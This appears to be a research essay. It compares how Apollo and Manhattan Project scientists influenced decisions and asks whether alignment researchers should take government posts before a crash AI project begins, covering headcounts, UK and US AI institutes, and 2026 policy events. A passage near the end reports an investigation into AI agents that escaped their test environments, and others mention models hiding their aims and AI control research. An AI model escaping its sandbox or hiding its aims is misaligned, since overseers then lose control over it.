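*Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes repeated rejections of Houbolt's case for lunar orbit rendezvous. Early in 1961, George Low's committee on a lunar landing sent one member to talk to Houbolt and dropped the idea on that member's advice. Low later called this his own mistake. In June another committee ranked the idea a distant third, with no first-place votes. The next committee included Houbolt but refused to discuss it, and its chairman told him to write his own minority report. In July a senior colleague praised a talk Houbolt was rehearsing but advised him to "throw out all that nonsense" about lunar orbit.

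The skeptics were reasonably worried, because nobody had yet joined two spacecraft anywhere, and if the lander missed the main craft 240,000 miles from Earth, its crew would die. Houbolt complained that the skeptics would not study his figures before deciding.

Houbolt had written to Seamans once in May 1961. He wrote again on November 15, nine pages this time, bypassing all his superiors, and feared he might lose his job for it. "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" he asked. Seamans replied within two weeks and passed the letter to Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor. Holmes disliked the breach of procedure but showed the letter to his deputy, Joseph Shea, who had just joined NASA. Shea mildly preferred assembly in Earth orbit, but he went to Virginia to hear Houbolt, found the analysis convincing, and ordered more detailed studies.

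By then Robert Gilruth's spacecraft engineers were coming around to the method too. They had been trying to design a large craft that would let the astronauts see the ground as they landed, and had considered a glass bubble and even a porch. A small, separate lander solved the problem. Von Braun endorsed the method in June 1962, against the wishes of most of his staff, and NASA announced its decision on July 11.

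Gilruth maintained that NASA would have chosen lunar orbit rendezvous without Houbolt's "somewhat frantic efforts". Low, however, credited Houbolt's letter of November 1961 with bringing the idea back into consideration, and Seamans remembered Gilruth's people showing only disdain for the idea that year. Low's account deserves more weight than Gilruth's because it reflects badly on Low's own committee.

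Houbolt's years in government gave him time to work on the problem before Apollo began, but they did not make others listen to him. Those who did listen were often newcomers. Shea had been at NASA for days when he took up Houbolt's letter. In April 1961, James Chamberlin, one of the engineers NASA had hired from Avro Canada, was the only member of Gilruth's group who asked Houbolt for more material.

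Supporters of early placement can still fairly say that Apollo had a good answer ready because government engineers had been working on it since 1959. But engineers at Vought, a company in Dallas, had reached the same idea independently, and they presented it in Virginia on the day Michael first showed his figures to colleagues there. NASA could have got the idea from industry, though a contractor might not have fought for it as stubbornly as Houbolt did.

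### The Interim Committee

The scientists who tried to change how the United States used the atomic bomb had much less success. In the spring of 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic energy. Its members, according to Atomic Archive, included Vannevar Bush, James Conant, Karl Compton, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. A Scientific Panel of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and Enrico Fermi advised the committee. All four had come to the project from universities.

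In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, said that Stimson did not ask the members whether to use the bomb. Stimson thought he and General George Marshall should advise the president on that. The committee nevertheless discussed how to use it. According to the National Security Archive, the members agreed on May 31 that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. The next day they concluded that the bomb should be used on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

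### The Franck Report

On June 2 Arthur Compton briefed the staff of his Chicago laboratory on the committee's work. Some were alarmed and formed their own committee under James Franck, a Nobel Prize winner who had worked there since 1942. Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg were among its seven members, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, June 11, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long. Other countries already knew the basic physics and might catch up in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.) It argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that such an agreement would need trust. It would be hard to persuade anyone that a country wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and used without warning. Franck's committee therefore proposed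 first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterward, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

They argued that even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race was coming, the country should delay its start and build up a larger stock of bombs first. They said an early attack would only encourage other countries to begin.

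Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. Officials falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton left the report for Stimson with a covering note in which he criticized its recommendations, though he also urged Stimson to study it. Project officials later inked out some of the report's sentences in every copy.

The Scientific Panel gave its own advice on June 16. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but said they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand that the United States had made considerable progress on atomic weapons. They also said that as scientists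 they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice. It also recommended that President Truman tell Stalin about the project at their coming conference, which gave some support to the scientists who wanted more openness. Five days later Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarized the Franck Report's main arguments for him. The scientists lost the argument even though Stimson's office had heard their case against a surprise attack, so better access would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

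### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard had tried to reach the White House before Franck did. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the long-term dangers of the bomb, and Albert Einstein asked the president to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died in April, and Szilard took his arguments to Byrnes, who rebuffed him.

In July Szilard turned to a petition, which he also sent to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he told them that people were condemning Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse for staying silent.

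The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to consider his moral responsibilities first. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including Szilard and Eugene Wigner, as well as the director of the biology division, at least four members of the laboratory's health staff, and many junior chemists and physicists.

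Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves did not send it on to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it. Truman never saw it. Officials later sorted the signers into two lists, "Important" and "Not Important", probably so they could retaliate against them.

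Compton wanted to know how widespread these views were, so he asked Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, to hold a poll. Section chiefs showed their staff five options, and each person put the number of one of them in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective | 23 |
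| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 39 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 |

Either side could cite these results. Five in six voters wanted some kind of demonstration before or instead of full use. But about three in five chose one of the two options that began with military use in Japan, and an official might have called the attack on Hiroshima a military demonstration. The results also reached Compton a month after he had signed the panel's advice.

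### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, reached Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British mission, after Groves made an exception to let him in without British citizenship. Rotblat told The New York Review of Books that he heard Groves say at a dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to control the Soviet Union. Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, he explains that he decided he no longer had a reason to be there when he learned, toward the end of 1944, that Germany had given up its project long before.

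According to Digital Commonwealth's description of a later interview with Joseph Rotblat, US authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

Rotblat's departure changed nothing in the project, whereas Robert Bacher's threat to resign had helped to keep Los Alamos civilian. Bacher was going to run experimental physics, he made his condition known in advance, and several other physicists shared his objection. Rotblat was one physicist among many, and because he could not explain why he was leaving, he could not persuade anyone to follow him. A safety researcher who resigned from a secret AI project might be in the same position.

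### Authority, access and date of arrival

The table compares the people who tried to change a decision.

| Who | When they joined | Post | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | 27 months after launch | Head of human spaceflight | All-up testing | NASA did it |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Before launch | Saturn managers and engineers | Testing stage by stage | Mueller overruled them |
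| Houbolt | Before launch | Research engineer | Lunar orbit rendezvous | NASA chose it after a long campaign |
| Szilard | Before launch | Chief physicist at Chicago | Published terms before any use | Truman never saw the petition |
| Franck | Within a year of launch | Senior scientist at Chicago | A demonstration first | The Scientific Panel disagreed |
| Rotblat | 2 years after launch | Physicist at Los Alamos | To end his own part in the work | The work went on without him |

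When scientists joined explains very little about whether they could change decisions in these cases. Mueller came late and overruled people who had been building rockets together for decades. Szilard, who helped bring fission to Roosevelt's attention in 1939, had been involved longer than almost anyone, but he could not get a petition past Groves. Formal authority explains Mueller's success much better, and Houbolt succeeded when he reached someone who had it.

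But authority and access were not always enough to change decisions. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote to Stimson's office on June 27 to propose giving Japan a preliminary warning. He had no more effect than Franck. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, joined the project in late 1943. He met Roosevelt and Churchill the next year to discuss the bomb's consequences for the world, but he failed to persuade them.

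What people asked for also mattered. Mueller and Houbolt offered NASA's leaders a quicker way to do what they already wanted to do. Franck and Bard asked Stimson to take a risk with a weapon he hoped would end the war. Arneson says in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Stimson worried about the bomb but never really wavered in thinking it should be used. With so few and such different cases, it is hard to say how much of Franck and Bard's failure this difference explains, but it probably explains more than when the scientists joined.

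Supporters of early placement might reply that people who arrive early are more likely to end up with authority. Bush and Conant are good evidence for this, because they had run government research since 1940 and had seats on the Interim Committee five years later. But Lyman Briggs and Ross Gunn were both working on uranium for the government in 1939, and neither had much say once the main project began. Bush and Conant also started at the top of a new agency, whereas most early placements would be in more junior posts.

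Even Bush could be left out of decisions. In September 1944 he learned that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about postwar atomic relations without consulting his American advisers. The only technical adviser present was Churchill's. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush wrote that he was appalled because he believed the president had only partly thought the matter through.

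### Design and use

The premise that scientists who join late cannot influence decisions is therefore false for technical design, at least when the newcomer has authority or can reach someone who does. It is closer to true for decisions about using a weapon, but scientists who joined early had no more influence over those, so recruiting experts sooner would not obviously have helped.

Advocates of early placement want alignment experts to influence both the design of AI systems and their use. Design includes how a project trains and tests its systems. But the advocates worry most about whether to stop a training run, whether to release a system and how much power to give it. These look more like decisions about use, and career advice that steers people toward policy posts is mostly aimed at influencing these decisions.

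Technical and political questions are harder to separate in AI than they were in 1945. The Scientific Panel could say that physicists had no special competence to decide whether to bomb a city. An alignment expert who thinks a system is hiding its real aims is making a technical claim, and she has an argument Franck did not have: if she is right, the system won't do what its owners want either. She would still be asking a leader in a hurry to slow down, as Rudolph asked Mueller, who took the risk anyway and succeeded.

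NASA hired Mueller from industry more than two years after Apollo began, into a post where he could stop a mission. He told Air & Space that he spent about four months in the summer of 1968 examining whether to send Apollo 8 to the Moon, and that it would not have gone if he had been uncomfortable with the decision. An alignment expert would need a post like his to stop a dangerous system.

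## Whether a government AI project could recruit in the same way

When Ruben Mettler refused to run human spaceflight, NASA could hire George Mueller from the same company. A government AI project would have far fewer alignment experts to choose from if its first choice refused.

### How many alignment researchers there are

In 2025 very roughly 600 people around the world worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, about double the number in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The technical researchers worked for around 70 employers, most of which had ten or fewer safety researchers. The larger employers included Britain's AI Security Institute with about 50, the AI company Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with 31.

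Other counts of safety staff at the companies are much higher. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, whereas the estimate of 600 includes only 15 people there. The gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work. For example, someone who stops customers from using a chatbot to write scam messages works on safety, but may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding something.

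Published research suggests that the pool of potential recruits extends well beyond the 600. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025. Two of the three had already accepted 999 in 2026. About five in six of the 2026 papers had no visible connection to a known safety organization or funder. A project could therefore also recruit people who have done some alignment research without making a career of it.

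Still, the field is small for a crash program. The thirty physicists who got the first radar working at MIT were about half of one percent of American physicists. Thirty alignment researchers would be 5 percent of the 600 in the field, many of whom live outside the United States. To recruit a hundred of them at Oppenheimer's success rate of about 45 percent, a project would have to approach about 220, more than a third of the field.

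Junior people would be easier to find. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 alone, but the field is short of experienced researchers who can supervise them, which is the opposite of the difficulty Los Alamos had. An AI project could probably hire many capable young researchers within months and still lack people to tell them what to work on.

### What a contract would bring with it

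If the project worked through contracts with AI companies, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expected, the companies' safety staff could stay in their jobs. They would already know the models, and they would keep their salaries, much as physicists stayed on their universities' payrolls under the OSRD's contracts.

The number of safety staff the project gained this way would depend on which company won the contract. Olson counted two or three at xAI and roughly 200 at OpenAI. An official choosing between companies would look at the quality of their models, their security and perhaps their politics, and might not consider the size of their safety teams.

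The number could shrink again inside the company. Olson counted about 3.4 percent of the workforce as safety staff, so if only a core team of 300 moved to a secure site, much as Aschenbrenner imagined, a proportional share would be about ten people. Government contracts sometimes include a clause naming key people whom the contractor must assign to the work, and officials could use one to insist on alignment researchers. Someone in government would have to think of this before the contract was final, which is a fair argument for having at least a few experts there.

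Company staff would also be checking their own employer's work. For a second opinion, the project could contract separately with nonprofits and universities, as the British government quickly did in 2023. Within 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had announced partnerships with ARC Evals (later METR) and the security firm Trail of Bits. It also planned to work with Redwood Research and RAND, and was borrowing two people from another nonprofit.

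### Pay and willingness to serve

NASA executives who left for industry usually gained no more than $3,000 a year. The gap is much wider in AI. The British institute says it makes most of its technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000), as quoted on Jobs Radar, a site that copies job advertisements. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

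Those recruits show that some researchers will work for a tenth of their market value, at least for what some of them call a "tour of duty". But the taskforce found that its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join government. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes the taskforce explaining that the leading AI organizations attracted researchers with their prestige and the chance to learn there, as well as with money.

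A crash program could afford to match what the companies pay. Paying a hundred researchers $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training the models. The obstacle is the law on federal salaries, but Congress can change that law, as it did for NASA in 1961, and the program can avoid it entirely by hiring researchers through contracts.

Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to get around. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led the British taskforce, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. Anthropic is now worth more than two hundred times what it was at the start of 2023. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. A researcher with most of her savings in company shares would face the same choice, and might have only a few days to make it in a sudden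 launch.

Scientists' willingness to join also depends on what the project is for. In 1943, nearly all physicists accepted beating Germany to the bomb as a good reason. An AI project might start in peacetime, with the aim of staying ahead of China. Some alignment researchers would join because they thought the project was going ahead anyway and needed them. Others would think it made a dangerous race worse. Nobody knows how large each group is, and Oppenheimer's success rate could easily be too optimistic as an estimate for an AI project.

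### Nationality, clearance and secrecy

The British institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. The head of its red team, the group that simulates attacks on AI models, is a 25-year-old American. But the ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Someone who moved to London in the month of a launch would not normally qualify until a year after a 12-month project had ended.

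Some jobs at the institute don't require vetting, so foreigners can start work in them without it, but they can't necessarily advise the people making decisions. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how slow and restrictive clearances can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain long from sharing what they know in classified meetings. Even when the institute advertised for a manager to recruit people from AI companies, it required applicants to hold a clearance already.

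The United States would probably have more trouble recruiting for an AI project, because it generally gives clearances only to its own citizens and its AI companies employ many foreigners. Clearance delays are a matter of policy, though. General Groves let people start work before they were cleared. A president who wanted an AI project badly enough could allow the same, though one more worried about spies might reasonably refuse.

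Early placement helps with clearances more than with most other obstacles, since nobody can speed up two years of residence. A foreign researcher who moved in 2024 would qualify in 2026, though she could spend those two years at a university in London instead of working for the government.

Secrecy could keep out even researchers with clearances, as Daniel Kokotajlo predicts. Milder secrecy already affects the British institute. Its researchers test models from the leading companies but get no information about how the companies trained them. The institute also shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies. Someone studying whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test would benefit from seeing the training data, but she would need to work inside the company or on a project that controlled the data.

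### How Britain staffed its institute

The closest modern example of recruiting after launch is the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 to assess the risks of the most capable AI models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It does not build frontier models, but it needed the same kind of people as a government AI project would, and it hired most of them after it started.

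The taskforce's launch can reasonably be dated to June 2023, when Hogarth arrived. The department that housed it had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April.

| Date | Time since Hogarth arrived | Technical staff or result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | None | One researcher in the whole department |
| September 2023 | 11 weeks | A team with more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them |
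| October 2023 | About 4 months | Research team tripled; 150 years of experience |
| February 2024 | Almost 8 months | 23 technical researchers; tests of unreleased models under way |
| May 2024 | 11 months | More than 30 technical researchers |
| Spring 2026 | Nearly 3 years | About 250 staff of all kinds |

The October figures come from Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and the May 2024 figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The latest total is from the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, the same advertisement that required a clearance. The New York Times reported only about 100 employees in May 2026, but it may have counted only researchers, and the institute should know how many people it employs.

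The first recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two other safety research centers. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger, who led an alignment group at Cambridge, helped plan the research. These arrangements resemble the leave that universities gave physicists during the war. The taskforce also had an experienced civil servant, Ollie Ilott, to deal with the rest of the government. He came from the prime minister's office and had run a Covid strategy team, and Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy.

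Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023. Hogarth (2024) recalls in *AI Safety Institute* that one possible recruit told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving signed up that December. He explains in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that he did not start until April 2024 because he spent the months between on family travel and a mathematics project. A willing recruit may therefore take four months to arrive even when nobody else is causing a delay.

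This record weakens the time premise, but only for projects that last several years. The Radiation Laboratory had about thirty physicists at work seven weeks after its contract. The British institute took 11 months to pass thirty researchers, about seven times as long. But the institute was not a crash program. It was subject to Treasury controls and the normal rules on appointments, and it could not press companies to release people the way James Conant pressed the wartime laboratories. A project that was free of those rules and could press employers would probably hire faster.

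The people who came late had influence. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023, became chief technology officer within eight months and later advised the prime minister on AI. Within days of starting, Irving was helping to word the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Mythos publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the institute has no power to regulate, so its researchers can warn a company but cannot stop it.

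Rajkumar's case favors having someone in place beforehand, and one person in the right office a couple of months early seems to have been enough. He joined two months before Hogarth, influenced the government's plans to invest in AI safety, and then helped hire the first team. He had only three years of experience in frontier AI, and the minister who recruited him was already looking for ways to act.

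Keeping senior people was difficult. Krueger returned to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce announced as a research director in October 2023, had stepped back by February 2024. Gal has since left the research director's post. In May 2026 Irving announced that he was moving back to California for family reasons and starting a nonprofit for alignment research. He remains an adviser and says the job was his favorite. An expert who enters government five years before a project begins may well have left by then for reasons unrelated to the work.

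Irving also changed his mind about what a researcher gives up by joining government. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical research aside to advise on policy. He now calls that "a bad take". His reasons are that companies tend to pursue a narrow range of approaches to safety, and that independent researchers had much more to do than he had realized. When the institute began its research on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, no company had such protections. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed some. A post in a government laboratory therefore doesn't have to interrupt a research career, though one in an ordinary policy office probably would.

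### The American institute and its directors

The Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Three months later it named the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser. In April 2024, about five months after announcing the institute, it made Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano was one of the best-known alignment researchers in the world. He had led an alignment team at OpenAI and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board.

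The institute stayed small, with perhaps ten people in 2025. The Star puts its funding for 2026 at about $10 million, while the British institute has had £360 million in total. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more responsibility for national security and American competitiveness.

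In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. Burns had been at Anthropic since December 2024 and had previously worked at OpenAI, where he studied how a weaker supervisor can train a more capable model. Slashdot (2026), relaying The Washington Post, says he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior officials had not heard about the appointment beforehand. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, says the White House acted when it realized where he had worked.

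The department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen someone else. It chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall was resigning after three months. MeriTalk reports that the director of the standards institute above CAISI took over temporarily.

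Burns's removal is the best modern evidence for the selection premise. The government brought an alignment researcher to Washington and removed him within a week. Officials seem to have objected more to his former employer, Anthropic, than to his field. But many alignment researchers work or have worked at Anthropic, and a project run by officials who distrust the company might still refuse them all.

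Early placement could have helped Burns, because the White House would have had less reason to object to him if he had gone into government in 2024 instead of joining Anthropic. But he could not have known then which employer would count against him two years later, and a job under the previous administration might have done so too. Fall had the kind of government career that advocates of early placement recommend, and he was gone by the end of July.

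### Where the United States stands

By early December 2026, no publicly known American effort to build the most capable AI systems had the authority, money and leader that a launch requires, although the government had taken several steps toward controlling the companies that build them.

In November 2025 Trump signed an order that compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform where researchers could use AI to make discoveries. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mission is mainly about using AI for science, so it isn't a government AI project in the sense used here. But it could become the base for one, because the department's national laboratories have large computers, guarded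 sites and thousands of scientists with clearances.

In June 2026 the government also began to intervene in the release of new models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as de facto licensing.

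During that dispute the government heard from outside alignment and security experts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted reports on June 15 that three of Anthropic's specialists were meeting the Commerce Department in Washington. One was Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models and had once advised British prime minister Boris Johnson on AI. Outside experts could reach officials within days of a crisis, but these three represented the company whose models the government had just taken offline. An official without her own experts to consult would have had trouble deciding how much to believe them. If the government is to judge models before release, it needs its own experts now, whether or not a larger project ever begins.

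The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, sounds most like a launch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune, its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

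The Super Intelligence Force has access to the president, which Vannevar Bush thought essential in 1941, but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget or statutory authority. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and the public. None of the named members is an alignment researcher. Kupor's presence could matter if the Force ever becomes a real project, since his office administers many of the hiring rules that slow federal recruitment.

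The institute at Commerce has changed its name again. On September 29 Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, now calls it CAISSI. It is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases what people can do. This work is useful but ordinary, and there is no sign that it is part of a crash program.

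These steps weaken the notice premise a little, because anyone following them has had more than a year of signs that Washington's interest was growing. But no one could tell from them whether or when a launch would come. Trump mentioned the idea of the Force to Axios, and three days later there was a list of names. A president who can move that fast could probably also give the Force money and staff quickly, once Congress agreed or he found funds elsewhere.

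### Evaluators inside the companies

Alignment experts now have another way to get close access to the most capable models without joining the government or the companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

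If the government later took over one of these companies' projects, the evaluators would already know its models and people. In the meantime, they would have done their research and kept their independence. That might spare them some of the resistance that General Electric's engineers met at NASA's centers.

But the arrangement depends on access that the companies granted, and a government project could end that access on the first day by declaring the work secret. The evaluators' positions wouldn't entitle them to a clearance or give them the power to stop a training run. They may also make enemies in government, even though such a project might need them. Stan reports that the agency led by Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, is investigating METR, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments.

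Officials could keep the evaluators by writing their access into any contract with the companies and arranging clearances for those eligible. METR has only a few dozen employees, so it could not spare many more than six without neglecting its other work.

### How much a late start would cost

The following numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose a project lasts T months, and an expert becomes useful d months after launch, once she has heard about the job, accepted it, obtained any required clearance, moved, and learned how the project works. She misses d/T of the project.

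The table compares an AI project, assumed to last 12 or 24 months, with two older programs. Los Alamos had 33 months between Oppenheimer's selection as director in October 1942 and the first bomb test. Apollo had 98 months between Kennedy's speech and the first Moon landing.

| Months until useful (d) | AI project, 12 months | AI project, 24 months | Los Alamos, 33 months | Apollo, 98 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
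| 1 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 36% | 12% |

Apollo had time to wait a year for a good engineer. Oppenheimer took about five months to go from a list of names to a working laboratory, which was 15 percent of the time he had. The same five months would take up 42 percent of a 12-month AI project. The British institute reported its first tests of unreleased models almost eight months after Hogarth arrived, which would be nearly two-thirds of such a project.

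The formula simplifies a lot by treating every month as equally important. If the leaders settle early who can stop a training run, an expert who arrives in the fourth month has missed more than a third of what matters to her. She may have missed very little if the dangerous systems appear only near the end. For a company's own safety staff, d could be close to zero, because they already know the models.

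Delay does more harm in a short project, but that alone doesn't justify years of waiting in a government job. Suppose a researcher spends three years in a policy post and loses half her research time, or 18 months of work. Suppose also that there is a one in three chance that a project begins in that period and puts her to work. If she would have needed six months to become useful without the post, her early start gains her two months in the project on average. Early placement is then worthwhile only if a month inside the project is worth more than nine months of her ordinary research.

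That could well be true of a 12-month project. If the same work had to fit into 12 months instead of Apollo's 98, each month would matter about eight times as much. If d is 12 months, she would gain four months on average, and a project month would need to be worth only four and a half ordinary months. If d is three months, it would need to be worth 18.

Preparations that take less time from research do better on the same assumptions. If she spent one month getting a clearance through a part-time advisory role, and that cut d from six months to three, she would gain one project month on average for one month of lost research. She could also take a post in a government laboratory where, as Irving found, she could keep doing research. She would then lose almost no research time while waiting, and even a small chance of a project would justify taking the post.
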